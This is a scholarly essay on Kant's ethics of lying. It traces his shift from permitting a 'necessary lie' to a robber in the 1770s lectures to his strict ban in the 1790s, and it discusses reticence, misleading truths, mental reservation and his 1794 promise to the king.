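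*A Juridical Right to Lie* (2019) develops this comparison and argues that lying can be akin to using force to defend oneself or someone else. It also identifies a conflict within Kant's theory of law. Kant holds that people must obey the laws of their state, but a householder who tells the murderer where his friend is may become an accomplice under those laws. Varden argues that a court could not punish the householder, because running into a house does not give anyone a right to have its owner lie for him. Even if she is right, this shows only that the householder may tell the truth, not that he must.

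A Kantian might reply that a lie, unlike a blow, misuses the declarations people need to make contracts. This is a good reason to be more careful about permitting lies than about permitting force. But the bank and the baker can still use declarations after the law has changed, so Kant would have to identify some right that has become less secure.

Varden in effect makes another kind of exception, for lies to a Nazi officer. The officer claims to speak for the state, to which citizens normally owe truthful answers. Varden argues that a regime that strips part of its population of their rights is not a public authority, so nobody has a duty to tell its officers the truth. She still considers lying, like killing, wrong in general. Most people will welcome her conclusion, but it is hard to reconcile with Kant's essay. Kant says that we owe truthfulness to everyone, without distinction between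 persons, so the duty should not lapse when the person asking has no legitimate authority.

### Lies that concern no contract

Many lies have nothing to do with contracts. For example, a woman might tell her aunt that she loves the vase her aunt gave her, or a visitor might assure a dying man that his dead son is safe. Kant's argument applies to these lies only if distrust in one area of life spreads to declarations in general.

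Distrust about one matter often does not spread to others. People know that guests and relatives say insincere things about presents, but still trust them to pay their rent. They also adjust their trust to the occasion. A buyer may ignore the seller's remark that the car is "a joy to drive" but rely completely on his written statement that it has never been in an accident.

Kant could point out that a speaker cannot always tell which statements will have legal importance. The dying man may be about to make a will. If he believes that his son is alive, he may leave everything to him and nothing to the grandchildren. This gives the visitor a reason to hesitate, but the reason is based on possible harm, so it weighs less if the man has already made his will and disappears if he has nothing to leave.

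The argument in the lectures of the 1770s better explains why lies outside business are wrong. A false report about a distant earthquake corrupts a source of knowledge that people cannot replace by going to look for themselves, even though it breaks no contract. Wright (2019) defends a related view in a dissertation on Kant's theory of law. Ordinary people have to trust experts on subjects such as global warming, and Wright argues that justice requires the law to prohibit lies that abuse this trust. Wright calls this legal duty "veracity", to distinguish it from the more general ethical duty of truthfulness. It would forbid a scientist to mislead the public about the climate without requiring the householder to tell a murderer where his friend is hiding.

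## Did Kant always think that every lie is wrong?

In his ethics lectures of the 1770s, Kant already taught that a lie can wrong humankind without wronging the person who hears it. But he also said that a man may give a false answer to a robber. By the 1790s he no longer allowed this.

### Lies and innocent falsehoods

Kant inherited a distinction from natural law between a *mendacium*, a lie that wrongs someone, and a *falsiloquium*, any intentional false statement. A merchant who swears that a lame horse is sound tells a *mendacium*, because he cheats the buyer. A nurse who tells a reluctant patient that his medicine is wine tells only a *falsiloquium*, at least on Pufendorf's view, because she violates no one's rights. Bacin calls the distinction Grotian, after the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius.

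MacIntyre describes a tradition of excusing some untruths that goes back to Plato and some of the Greek Church Fathers. Some writers in this tradition said that an untruth told for a just reason is not a lie, so the ban on lying can stay absolute. Others said that it is a lie, but a permissible one, which means the ban has exceptions.

Timmermann (2025) writes in his book chapter *Kant's Duties of Truthfulness* that Kant accepted the distinction between lies and innocent falsehoods in his early lectures but rejected it in his later publications. Wood holds in *Kantian Ethics* (2008) that Kant uses "lie" as a technical term for an intentionally untruthful statement that is contrary to duty. This reading fits the lectures of the 1770s better than the Doctrine of Virtue, where Kant first defines a lie without mentioning duty and then argues that every lie violates a duty.

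### From the 1760s to 1803

| Source | Whom does a lie wrong? | Does Kant allow any false statements? |
|---|---|---|
| Herder's lecture notes, about 1763–64 | Possibly the liar | Probably |
| Ethics lectures, mid-1770s | Humankind, and sometimes the hearer | Yes, under force |
| *Groundwork*, 1785 | The person deceived | He does not discuss emergencies |
| Vigilantius's lecture notes, 1793–94 | The liar | Not in ethics |
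| Doctrine of Virtue, 1797 | The liar | No, though he leaves a question about politeness open |
| Reply to Constant, 1797 | Humankind | No |
| Lectures on education, published 1803 | The liar | No |

Johann Gottfried Herder took notes on Kant's ethics lectures as a student, most likely in the winter of 1763–64, according to *Notes from Kant's Moral Philosophy Lectures*, an online edition. Bacin cites a passage in these notes (27:59–60) as an early hint of Kant's view that a liar wrongs himself. But Timmermann and Walschots (2021), in *Kant's Lectures on Ethics*, warn that Herder reworked his notes at home and may have attributed things to Kant that he didn't say. The passage is therefore weak evidence that Kant held this view so early.

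In the mid-1770s, Kant treated truthfulness mainly as a duty to others. People can know what a man thinks only if he tells them, so a liar makes conversation worthless.

In the *Groundwork* the borrower's false promise wrongs the lender, but Kant does not ask what someone may say to a robber or a murderer. His followers had to work this out themselves, and they disagreed. Timmermann quotes an anonymous Kantian who, before Kant replied to Constant, imagined a terrified man hiding in his room and a stranger running in after him with a drawn sword. The Kantian thought it was a duty to deny that the man was there, but reported that other Kantians thought the opposite.

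Kant came closer to the strict view in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He describes a moderately honest man who could tell a harmless lie to get himself out of trouble, or even to help a deserving friend (5:87–88). The man refrains so that he will not secretly despise himself. Kant already locates what is bad about such a lie in the liar rather than in any harm it does, though he does not say that it could never be right.

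The notes of 1793–94, taken by Kant's friend Johann Friedrich Vigilantius, a lawyer, are stricter. In them Kant says that in law an untruth is a lie only if the speaker means to injure someone, whereas in ethics every *falsiloquium* is impermissible (27:700). He no longer thought that a *falsiloquium* could be innocent. He also argued against polite lies (27:701), which he only raises as a question in the Doctrine of Virtue.

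The same notes help explain why Kant gave two different accounts of lying in 1797. Timmermann and Walschots report that in 1793–94 he spoke of duties of right that a person owes to the humanity in his own person, although nobody can enforce them. He called them "the highest duties of all" (27:604). In 1797 he separated the duty to oneself from the duty of right. He left the first to ethics and based the second on the wrong done to humankind.

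Friedrich Theodor Rink published Kant's lectures on education in 1803, but that date does not show when Kant gave the advice in them. Kant tells parents to say "Shame on you!" to a child only for lying, so that the child will keep blushing at lies for life (9:478). He says that lying robs a person of the respect and credibility he should have for himself (9:489), and he rejects necessary lies (9:490).

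### The thief who asks about your money

The permission Kant later withdrew appears in a discussion of two robbers in his lectures of the 1770s (27:447–448; older English translation in *Lectures on Ethics*, 1930). One robber takes a man by the throat and asks where he keeps his money. Kant says that a false answer is not a lie, because the robber has no right to the truth and knows that the man will avoid telling it if he can.

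The other robber is the thief in Bacin's example, who knows that a man has money and asks him whether he is carrying any. The man would lose his money if he said yes or stayed silent, and saying no would be a lie.

Kant allows the man to say no, but only because the robber is using force to get an answer, will make wrongful use of it, and would not be stopped by silence. The lie is then "a weapon of defence". Kant's word for it is *Notlüge*, a necessary lie. This is translated as "white lie", which Timmermann objects does not convey how grave the situation must be.

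Kant's reason is that it makes no difference whether a robber extorts money or a statement. A man may push away a robber's hand when it reaches for his purse. If the robber instead forces him to say something that will lead to the purse, Kant thinks he may resist that too, and he can do so only by answering falsely. The same reasoning does not excuse a man who cheats a swindler in return, because nobody forced him to promise the swindler the truth.

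Kant treats the two robbers inconsistently. He says the false answer to the man who seizes his victim by the throat is not a lie, but the false answer to the man who asks about the money is a justified lie. MacIntyre distinguishes these two kinds of excuse. Bacin tries to reconcile the cases by arguing that the answer about the money is not a lie either, because a forced declaration is not a genuine one. This fits the tacit agreement that Timmermann finds in the lectures, since a robber who extorts a statement can hardly appeal to it. But Kant says plainly that the man who answers no tells a lie, and he calls forced statements the only case in which a necessary lie is justified.

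Kant was uneasy about the permission even then. If necessity excuses lying, he says, people might use it to excuse stealing, cheating and killing too. Everyone would decide for himself what counts as an emergency, and nobody could be certain how to apply moral rules. Shortly afterwards he adds that a lie is "intrinsically base" whether the liar means well or badly, and that a stout-hearted man "will not recognize" a case of necessity. It is hard to see how a lie can be intrinsically base and also a legitimate weapon of defence. Perhaps Kant thought that a frightened man may defend himself with a lie, but that a braver man would not want to.

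The householder in the reply to Constant meets all three conditions. The murderer demands a yes or no, and Timmermann thinks he does so by threatening to kill the householder too. He will use a true answer to commit murder, and silence will not protect the friend. The man in the lectures defends his own money, while the householder defends someone else. But if a man may lie to save his money, he surely has at least as good a reason to lie to save his friend's life. So Kant's reasoning in the 1770s allows the householder to say that his friend is not at home.

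### What Kant gave up

Kant had to stop treating forced statements as a special case before he could forbid a false answer to a robber. In ethics, he could do this by treating truthfulness as a duty a man owes to himself, rather than as part of an agreement among speakers. A robber who abuses such an agreement may lose its protection, but nothing he does can release the man from a duty to himself. Even under pressure, the man still chooses his words, and Kant came to think that he degrades himself by choosing false ones.

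This does not explain the reply to Constant, where Kant sets aside the duty to oneself. He says there that a lie wrongs humankind, but he had said the same in the 1770s while permitting a lie to the robber. So this claim alone cannot have led him to forbid the householder's lie, and he also needed the claim that the duty not to lie has no exceptions.

In the lectures, Kant limited the exception to statements extorted by force, because people might abuse a broader one. In 1797 he allowed no exception at all, because he thought even the smallest would make the laws of contract uncertain. He did not explain what had been wrong with his earlier comparison between extorting a statement and extorting money. This is a serious omission, because he still thought that people may defend themselves by force.

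The philosopher Sally Sedgwick has argued that Kant's view changed in letter but not in spirit. She treats the ban on lying as a fundamental principle that needs interpretation before anyone can apply it to a particular case, and the permission to lie to the robber could be part of that interpretation. MacIntyre replies that Kant considered this proposal in his answer to Constant and rejected it. Kant allows "middle principles" that define more closely how a principle applies, but says they can never contain exceptions to it. Sedgwick's reading might suit the lectures, but it contradicts what Kant wrote in 1797.

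### How far can we trust the lecture notes?

The evidence that Kant ever permitted a lie to a robber comes from students' notes on his lectures rather than from anything he published. Kant in the Classroom's *Moral Philosophy Notes*, an online guide to the manuscripts, lists 23 known sets of notes from his ethics lectures. Thirteen of them descend from a single original, written between 1774 and 1777, so even if the robber appears in all thirteen, they count as only one report of what Kant said.

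Copyists also made mistakes. The 1930 translation relies mainly on a copy that belonged to a student named Brauer, in which the painter Hogarth appears as "Argasti". Lewis White Beck, in his foreword to a later printing, thought this copy was probably the most authentic, but Wilhelm Krauß had compared twelve copies in 1926 and placed Brauer's in the least reliable group. Still, the robber who asks about the money also appears in Johann Friedrich Kaehler's notes, which Kant in the Classroom considers the closest to the original, so the case is not a slip in Brauer's copy.

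Another copy from the same group bears the name of Georg Ludwig Collins and the year 1784. Timmermann and Walschots explain that this is the date of the copy, not of the lectures. Kant gave the lectures about ten years before he published the *Groundwork* and nearly twenty before Vigilantius took his notes, so he had time to reconsider. Many scholars have mistakenly assumed that the lectures date from the mid-1780s, which would mean that Kant was telling students they might lie to robbers just before he published the *Groundwork*.

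Kant may also have been partly reporting the opinion of Baumgarten, who approved of some necessary lies. But Kant defends the lie to the robber on a different ground, that people may resist extortion, and he calls necessary lies a difficult point for moral philosophers. This suggests that he was working out his own answer more than summarising a textbook.

MacIntyre warns that the lectures are not "reliable evidence for Kant's developed views". He is right that nobody should use them to soften what Kant published twenty years later, but his warning is no reason to avoid using them to find out what Kant thought in the 1770s. Denis and Sensen, in *Kant's Lectures on Ethics*, likewise deny that the notes state Kant's views beyond doubt, but consider them uniquely valuable for understanding his moral philosophy as a whole.

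### Old age and bad temper

The British philosopher H. J. Paton offered the best-known explanation of Kant's strictness in a 1954 article. He preferred the milder view in Kant's lectures and regarded the reply to Constant as a lapse, written "in a bad temper in his old age", when Kant was 73. Paton suggested that Kant forgot he had never taught the doctrine Constant attributed to him, and defended it out of irritation. Kant may have taken Constant's criticism as an insult to himself and his country. Paton added that old men tend to fall back on the simpler beliefs of their childhood, and Kant grew up in a strict Pietist family.

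Kant says he remembers making the claim Constant attributes to him, though not where, and Timmermann finds no earlier publication in which he made it. Paton was right about this detail, but the rest of the explanation fits the dates badly. Vigilantius recorded the strict view three years before Constant's attack, and Kant had told a correspondent in 1792 that a harmless lie is still not innocent. He also defended the strict view in the Doctrine of Virtue, which is not a reply to Constant.

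Timmermann therefore agrees with Manfred Kuehn, a biographer of Kant, that strictness about truthfulness "represents his considered view on the subject". The evidence supports them for the 1790s, but it does not show that Kant had held the strict view throughout his career. The *Critique of Practical Reason* suggests that he moved towards it gradually. He had a reason for the change, because he had come to see truthfulness as something a person owes to himself, and such a duty still holds when the other person behaves badly. Paton could reply that Kant was already nearly seventy when Vigilantius took his notes, but age alone does not explain the change.

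In *Kantian Ethics*, Wood discounts the strict statements in a different way, as rhetorical exaggerations that Kant used partly for their effect on his audience. Timmermann objects that, by the standard of the 1796 essay, Kant would then have lied about lying in order to prevent lies.

Paton's explanation may still account for Kant's use of an argument about contracts to defend the ban, but Kant had already made up his mind about the ban itself. The claim that lies endanger contracts had been absent from his work for years, and Timmermann thinks Kant took it from Michaelis to have something to say to Constant. A hurried or irritated author might well reuse an old argument without checking how well it works.

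## What may a truthful person leave unsaid?

Kant's ban on lying covers what people declare, so it does not require them to declare everything they think. *Privacy, Respect and the Virtues of Reticence in Kant* (2010) observes that people often infer from Kant's strictness about lying that he must be equally strict about telling the whole truth. The essayist Thomas De Quincey mocked him for making it a duty to "point out the retreat of the innocent person" to a murderer. Timmermann replies that Kant never asks the householder to volunteer anything, only to be truthful if he has to speak.

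Kant had applied the same distinction to himself in a 1766 letter to the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, which Mahon quotes. He admits that he is convinced of many things he will never have the courage to say, but adds, "I shall never say anything I do not believe."

### The letter to Maria von Herbert

In August 1791 Maria von Herbert, a young Austrian who had studied Kant's philosophy closely, wrote to him for help. She had kept up a lie to a man she loved and then confessed it. She insisted that the lie hid no vice, but the man's love vanished and he now offered her only friendship. She wrote that only her reading of Kant had kept her from suicide, and that the categorical imperative was no help to her.

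Kant drafted a reply to von Herbert in the spring of 1792, which Rae Langton discusses in *Duty and Desolation*. He says that love and friendship ideally involve complete openness, but that people hold something back even from those closest to them because they fear others would despise them if they knew everything. He distinguishes this reticence, which leaves out part of the truth, from dishonesty, which is saying what one knows to be false. Von Herbert had lied, and Kant told her that if she regretted confessing the lie, she regretted having done her duty.

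Her letter does not reveal what the lie was about. Suppose that she had once been engaged to someone else. She was reticent if she never mentioned it, but she lied if the man asked her and she said no. Kant distinguishes these cases by what she declared, even though the man might be equally hurt and equally mistaken about her past in both.

*Kant and Maria von Herbert* (2006) defends the distinction between lying and reticence against Langton's objections by arguing that lying is necessarily deceptive, whereas a reticent person may only leave someone ignorant. This works well if the man has never wondered about earlier engagements, but less well if he has always assumed there were none and Herbert knows it, because her silence then leaves him in error and not merely in ignorance.

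Von Herbert wrote to Kant twice more, but he did not answer. In *Themes in von Herbert's letters to Kant*, Bol reads the three letters as an early critique of Kant's moral philosophy.

### Candour and reticence

Mahon argues that Kant's ban on lying is narrower than most people suppose, because Kant distinguishes lying from reticence and from other ways of misleading people with words, and truthfulness from candour. A candid person avoids saying what he disbelieves and also volunteers what he thinks, so someone can be truthful without being candid.

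Kant represents virtue as +*a*, a mere lack of virtue as 0 and vice as −*a* (6:384), a distinction Mahon cites in a note. If we apply it to speech, candour would be +*a*, reticence 0 and lying −*a*. A man who keeps his opinions to himself lacks candour, but he does not do its opposite, which is to lie.

Kant does not treat complete candour as a strict duty. In *Religion* (6:190) he says that human nature does not contain candour, which he understands as telling the whole truth one knows. But he says we must demand sincerity of everyone, so that whatever people say is truthful. It is also unclear what telling the whole truth would involve. Mahon quotes the philosopher Mark Kingwell, who asks whether it would mean saying everything he knew, everything he could remember or only what was relevant.

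Friendship comes closest to requiring candour, since Kant tells von Herbert that ideal friendship requires openness. But in the Doctrine of Virtue (6:471–472) he limits this openness to what is compatible with mutual respect.

Silence is usually optional, but it becomes a duty when speaking would wrong someone. A friend may not pass on a secret without permission (6:472), and Kant condemns spreading information that damages a person's honour, even if it is true (6:466). Sorensen and Proops add that Kant considers even true gossip about the dead disrespectful. So a woman who knows that her neighbour was once in prison should not tell the other neighbours. If someone asks her, she may decline to discuss him, but she may not say that he has never been in prison.

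According to Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies*, most people think that keeping secrets is generally permissible and lying is generally wrong, with exceptions in both cases. Kant's view is close to this, but he allows no exceptions for lies.

### Silence, evasion and packed bags

A silent person normally declares nothing. But suppose a committee chair asks anyone with a financial interest in a contract to speak up, and a member whose wife owns the company says nothing. Everyone takes his silence to mean he has none. If declarations need not use words, as Bacin holds, his silence may well be a lie. Kant leaves such cases open, and the duty to be truthful is hard to apply unless we know when silence counts as an answer.

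Evasive answers are another way to avoid lying. In the lectures of the 1770s (27:449), Kant permits a person to equivocate to silence a questioner who is trying to get the truth out of him. Sorensen and Proops think Kant means giving vague answers here, not using double meanings. In their example, a lawyer asks a woman her age, and she replies that she is over 21. The lawyer learns that she is legally an adult and that she does not intend to tell him more.

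Kant warns that equivocation is much harder to use when we have said that we are giving our own views, because the other person may draw a conclusion from it, "and then I have deceived him". He therefore knew that people can deceive without saying anything false. The remark does not make clear whether he thought this was wrong in itself or only a risk.

Athanasius, a fourth-century bishop, deceived his pursuers with a true statement, according to a story that MacIntyre retells. The emperor's men were chasing him up the Nile when they met him coming downstream. They did not recognise him and asked whether Athanasius was close. He answered, "He is not far from here," and they hurried on. Since he believed what he said, he did not lie by Kant's definition, although he meant to mislead them.

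People can also deceive without using words. In the 1770s lectures (27:446–447), Kant describes a man who packs his bags so that others will think he is going on a journey. They draw the conclusion he wants, but Kant says he has not lied, because they have no right to demand a declaration of his plans. The example appears again in the lecture notes of 1793–94, where, as Proops and Sorensen explain, Kant divides intentional deception into deception by action and by declaration, and counts only the latter as lying.

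Under this classification, the man with the luggage is not a liar, but he may still be doing wrong. He might pack his bags to lure a burglar into a house where the police are waiting, or to frighten a creditor into accepting half of what he is owed. Deceiving the creditor in this way is fraudulent, and Kant would need some reason other than the duty of truthfulness to condemn it.

### Obedient servants and anxious authors

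In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:431), Kant asks whether polite phrases are lies, such as the "humble, most obedient servant" with which he signed the dedication of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He remarks that they deceive nobody, but he leaves the question unanswered.

Proops and Sorensen connect this remark with a distinction in the *Anthropology* (7:149–150) between deception and illusion. An illusion can persist when one knows the truth. A man in a wig still looks as if he has hair to people who know he is bald. Similarly, "your obedient servant" sounds deferential to a reader who knows the writer will do as he pleases.

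If Bacin is right that a lie need not involve an intention to deceive, we cannot excuse the phrase merely because it deceives nobody. A better explanation is that the writer is using a conventional closing, not declaring what he thinks. He would be making a declaration if he wrote in the body of the letter that he would carry out any orders he received.

In Kant's next, harder example, an author asks someone for an opinion of his work. The person could avoid answering by joking about how awkward the question is, Kant suggests, but not everyone has a joke ready, and the author will take the slightest hesitation as an insult. Kant again does not say whether the person may then tell the author what he expects to hear.

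Kant's definition suggests that insincere praise of an author's work is a lie, because the author wants a real opinion and may believe the praise. Kant had also rejected polite lies in the lectures of 1793–94. Sánchez Polo reports Timmermann's view that such casuistical questions cannot override a perfect duty. They may be exercises in applying the duty rather than signs that it has exceptions.

A truthful person talking to an author about her book still has some choice about what to say. If he disliked the book but admired one chapter, he can praise that chapter. He is being reticent, and the author can ask about the rest if she wants to know more. But if he says "I couldn't put it down" because he had promised to return the book that evening, his statement is true but misleads her.

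### Mental reservation

Some Catholic writers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries defended mental reservation, in which the speaker says part of a sentence aloud and completes it silently, so that the whole sentence is true. Sorensen and Proops give the example of a priest in Reformation England, where the authorities hunted Catholic clergy. When an official asks whether he is a priest, he says, "I am not a priest," and silently adds "of Apollo". God hears the complete sentence, so the priest supposedly lies to no one.

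People also used this technique when making promises. A debtor could say "I promise to pay" while silently adding "you or someone else", and then give the money to a friend. The philosopher Blaise Pascal ridiculed a Jesuit rule that allowed a man to say "I will do it" and mean that he would do it if he did not change his mind.

Kant's definition of a lie rules this out. The priest declares to the official that he is not a priest, which he does not believe, and his silent words are not part of that declaration. If they were, nobody would ever have to lie, since a suitable silent addition can make any false statement true. The borrower who promises to repay a loan could silently add "in another life". Kant also condemned secret reservations in politics. *Perpetual Peace* (1795) begins by denying that a treaty makes peace if the parties secretly keep back a reason for a future war (8:343).

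### Kant's promise to the king

Kant's own conduct is a harder case. In October 1794 King Friedrich Wilhelm II, through his minister Wöllner, reprimanded Kant for his writings on religion and threatened him with "unpleasant measures". Kant replied that, as His Majesty's most loyal subject, he would stop lecturing and publishing on religion altogether. The king died in November 1797, and the following year Kant published on religion again, in *The Conflict of the Faculties*. In a note (7:10), he explained that he had chosen the phrase about being a loyal subject carefully, so as to give up his freedom only for the king's lifetime, since he would no longer be this king's subject after the king died.

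MacIntyre accepts Kant's explanation and concludes that Kant misled the censors without lying, a distinction Kant thought morally important. The philosopher Bernard Williams also believes that Kant avoided a lie, but accuses him of making a fetish of assertion.

Sorensen and Proops argue that Kant did lie. In their view, the phrase is only an aside and does not limit the promise. They compare it with "I guarantee, as your devoted fan, that these guitar strings will not break", a guarantee that still holds if the speaker stops being a fan. They add that courts interpret an ambiguous contract against the person who drafted it, and Kant drafted this promise.

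Such phrases do sometimes limit a promise. Sorensen and Proops allow that a man might promise to look after a cat as a friend but not as a colleague. If a woman says, "As treasurer, I promise to publish the accounts every March," she need not keep publishing them after she leaves office. Everyone understands that her promise ends then because the task belongs to her office. But nothing in Kant's letter suggested to the king that the promise would end at the king's death.

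Kant might also have said that the king had forced the promise out of him, or that a promise lapses when the person who received it dies. Sorensen and Proops show that neither excuse fits his other views. In his lectures on natural law, Kant says that someone who makes a promise under coercion and confirms it with an oath has an ethical duty to keep it (27:1366). Elsewhere, he describes a poor father who is looking after a rich man's money when the rich man dies (8:286). Kant thinks even a child of eight or nine can see that the father may not keep the money. The comparison with the father is weaker, because the rich man's heirs now own the money, whereas it is unclear who would inherit a claim to Kant's silence.

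Even if Sorensen and Proops are right about what the words meant, Kant may have misunderstood the words. They say that he would still have made a lying promise, even if he thought he had cleverly avoided one. But by Kant's definition at 6:429, a lie must be an *intentional* untruth, so a foreigner who promises to come on Thursday, thinking that "Thursday" means Tuesday, has not lied.

Kant's mistake, if he made one, was less innocent. He wanted the king to believe that he meant to stop writing about religion for good, though he did not. Athanasius also wanted to be misunderstood, but once the soldiers learned who he was, they would have had to admit that his answer was true. The king's ministers would not have had to admit that Kant had promised silence on religion only for the king's lifetime, because the words "while you live" were only in Kant's mind. His promise therefore looks more like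 a mental reservation than a misleading truth, so Sorensen and Proops have a stronger argument than MacIntyre.

The wording of the letter is somewhat uncertain. Sorensen and Proops rely on a draft that says "I hereby promise this", and the letter itself may have been destroyed in the Second World War. In the version Kant published, he says only that he thinks the surest course is to declare solemnly that he will abstain. But that declaration would still be a lie if he did not intend to abstain.

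Sorensen and Proops go further and conclude that Kant did not really believe his own ban on lying. They point to other apparent lies, such as his claim in *The Conflict of the Faculties* that he had always signed his writings, although he had published ten anonymously. They grant that an occasional lie would not be decisive evidence. The care Kant says he took over his phrasing in 1794 counts against their conclusion, since a man with no scruples about lying to the king would not have needed a loophole. But if he invented the loophole afterwards, his explanation of it was also a lie.

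### Is misleading any better than lying?

A misleading truth can do as much damage as a lie, and the person who tells it may want the same result. Mahon quotes Corrie ten Boom, who helped hide Jews in the Netherlands during the war. She complained about one such deception that "it isn't logical to say the truth and do a lie".

The German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a younger contemporary of Kant, rejected the distinction. According to Sorensen and Proops, he thought that anyone who intentionally deceives is lying, even if he says only true things, and that leaving someone's error uncorrected is also a lie, even if one did not cause it. He reasoned that people have a duty to perfect one another and that errors make them less free. Kant denied this duty because a person can perfect himself only by setting his own ends according to his own idea of duty (6:386). This is a good reason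 not to require people to correct every error they notice, but it does not justify causing errors.

MacIntyre suggests defending Kant's distinction on the ground that a speaker is responsible for what he asserts, while his hearers are responsible, at least in some cases, for any mistaken conclusions they draw from it. But the soldiers who questioned Athanasius were not careless. People rarely speak of themselves as "he", and listeners constantly have to rely on such expectations. When a guest asks for milk and his host says that there is a shop on the corner, the guest reasonably concludes that the shop is open. If the host knows that it closed last year, he can hardly blame the guest for the mistake.

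A better defence is that a hearer can protect himself against misleading truths by asking a more exact question. The soldiers could have asked, "Are you Athanasius?" Athanasius would then have had to admit it or refuse to answer. If people never lie, anyone who suspects a trick can get past it by asking further questions, whereas a liar can answer each one with another lie. But this protects only people who know what to ask. A patient who knows nothing about medicine may not notice that his surgeon has given him an operation's overall success rate but not the rate for people his age.

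Some of Kant's arguments against lying give more support than others to the distinction between lying and misleading with the truth. A person who misleads with the truth does not turn himself into a speaking machine, because his words agree with his thoughts. But he may still put a false appearance in place of the person he is, and his misleading truths can make business agreements as unsafe as lies would. The distinction is therefore easier to defend if lying is wrong because the speaker's words contradict his thoughts than if it is wrong because other people can't rely on him.

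### Saving a friend without lying

Misleading truths are most tempting in emergencies. Sánchez Polo reports that Timmermann considers protecting the friend with misleading implicatures, which are things a speaker suggests without stating them. If the householder did see his friend by the river that morning, he might tell the murderer, "I saw him by the river this morning," and let him conclude that the friend is still there. Timmermann thinks a virtuous householder would not regard lying as a real option, and would instead look for a way to both be truthful and protect his friend.

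Earlier defenders of truthfulness had worked out several ways of keeping a secret without lying. Timmermann writes that Augustine praised a bishop, Firmus, who told the emperor's messengers that he would neither lie nor betray the man he was hiding, and held out under torture. Augustine saw that if the pursuers asked about a particular place, refusing to answer might reveal that the man was there. He advised saying, "I know where he is, but I will never point it out." This misleads no one, but it takes courage and may not stop the pursuers from searching the house.

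Timmermann also reports that Michaelis advised telling the murderer the truth, because the murderer would think it a lie. A householder who did this would still intend to deceive, but he would declare only what he believes. Unlike the other evasions, this one is possible even if he has to answer yes or no, but he would be risking his friend's life on a guess about what the murderer will believe.

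MacIntyre, discussing Mill's exceptions to the rule against lying, says that people who take precautions will seldom need to lie to keep information from those it would harm. If a lie seems necessary, this may show a lack of wit, ingenuity or foresight, which he considers a moral failure in itself. That criticism could apply to people who plan to shelter fugitives, since they have time to rehearse their answers, but it would be harsh on a householder whose friend has just run in with a murderer close behind. Kant himself did not expect everyone to have a clever answer ready when an author asked whether they liked his book.

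## Do the arguments support a ban without exceptions?

When no evasion will save his friend, the householder has to choose between lying and giving him away. Whether he may lie depends on how strong the duty of truthfulness is. People who agree that lying is wrong may mean any of three things:

- Lying always counts against an act, though other considerations may count for more.
- Lying is almost always wrong.
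- No circumstances permit a lie.

Kant held that no circumstances permit a lie, so a single permissible lie would prove him wrong. Two weaker claims allow exceptions, and neither implies the other. The first is that there is something bad about every lie. Someone who believes this may still tell dozens of polite lies a year because she thinks kindness usually matters more. The second is that lying is almost always wrong. Someone who believes this may see nothing bad about the researchers' lie to the volunteer who had agreed to be lied to.

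Explaining why lying is wrong does not settle whether it is always wrong. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard distinguishes three explanations. Intuitionists think lying is wrong just because it is lying, consequentialists because it does harm, and Kantians because it violates the hearer's autonomy. If lying is wrong because it does harm, preventing a greater harm can justify a lie. A Kantian who appeals to the hearer's autonomy still has to say whether lying is wrong when the hearer is about to kill someone.

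Kant's five grounds differ in whom they count as wronged and in which lies they cover:

| Ground | Who is wronged | Lies it covers | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lying maxim cannot be a universal law | Nobody in particular | Lies that would fail if everyone in the liar's position told them | The emigrant's false promise to a lender |
| A lie uses the person deceived | The hearer | Lies that depend on the hearer's ignorance | The lie to the volunteer |
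| A lie misuses speech | The liar | Every lie, if the purpose of speech creates a duty | A false answer at swordpoint |
| A lie degrades the liar | The liar | Every lie, if every lie is degrading | The neighbour's false confession |
| A lie weakens trust in declarations | Humankind | Lies that make contracts less secure | The householder's answer to the murderer |

### What a perfect duty adds

Kant calls the duty not to lie a perfect duty, meaning one that allows no exceptions to suit inclination. A man may turn down one charity because he gave to another last week, but he may not make a false promise because he kept his last nine. This rules out lying for convenience but leaves open what he should do when his reason for lying is a moral one.

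In *Duty and Deontology*, the American philosopher Barbara Herman holds that a duty can be perfect without being unconditional. Ordinary promises, for example, lapse in disasters and when keeping them would threaten someone's life. Kant himself allows people to use violence against an aggressor, and his table of moral concepts in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:66) includes rules of exception. So he must have a special reason for allowing no exceptions to the ban on lying.

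Kant's account of moral conflict gives no reason for a ban on lying that has no exceptions. At 6:224 he says that two duties can never conflict, because a duty makes an action necessary, and two opposed actions cannot both be necessary. Only grounds of obligation, considerations that would create a duty if nothing stronger opposed them, can conflict. When they do, the stronger ground prevails and the other creates no duty.

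Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way she finds an injured cyclist with nobody else around. Her promise is a ground for walking on, and the cyclist's injury is a ground for stopping. If the injury is the stronger ground, she has no duty to be at lunch, so she doesn't violate a duty by missing it.

The householder also has two opposed grounds of obligation, his friend's danger and the demand for truthfulness. Under Kant's rule, at most one of them creates a duty, but the rule doesn't determine which. MacIntyre takes Kant to hold that a perfect duty such as truthfulness can never give way to another ground. Korsgaard likewise says that for Kant imperfect duties always come second to perfect ones, so the duty to help a friend has no force if the lie is impermissible. But this ranking applies only once we know that the householder has a duty to be truthful to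 the murderer. If truthfulness is only a ground of obligation in his case, his friend's life might be a stronger one.

MacIntyre doubts that anyone can weigh truthfulness against an innocent life, and suspects that talk of weighing them disguises an arbitrary choice. He raises a similar difficulty for the English writer Samuel Johnson, who thought that a man may lie to a murderer because he has a prior obligation not to betray the victim, but that nobody may lie to a sick man to avoid alarming him. MacIntyre asks what ranks these obligations, if not their consequences. The question is fair, but Kant faces it too, because someone who always puts truthfulness above a friend's life has also ranked them and must justify the ranking.

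### From truthful thinking to truthful speech

A defender of the strict view can look for that reason in Kant's theory of virtue, starting with lies that people tell themselves:

1. Virtue is the strength to act on principle against inclination, and nobody can exercise it without thinking truthfully about what they are doing and why.
2. Lying to oneself destroys this truthful thinking, so it can never serve virtue, however good the liar's purpose.
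3. People tend to disguise selfish motives as good ones, and they cannot reliably tell when they have done so.
4. Someone who allows himself to lie to others when his motive is good has to trust his own account of his motive.
5. Allowing lies to others therefore invites lies to oneself, so a person who wants to think truthfully must never lie to anyone.

The last two steps are a reply to a proposal based on the work of the sixteenth-century theologian Navarrus. He separated outer lies from inner ones, which made it possible to say that a person who speaks falsely to others can remain truthful before God. A modern reader might say the same of the householder, who lies to the murderer but is honest with himself about wanting to protect his friend. A strict Kantian will reply that the householder cannot be sure of his motive and may simply be afraid for himself.

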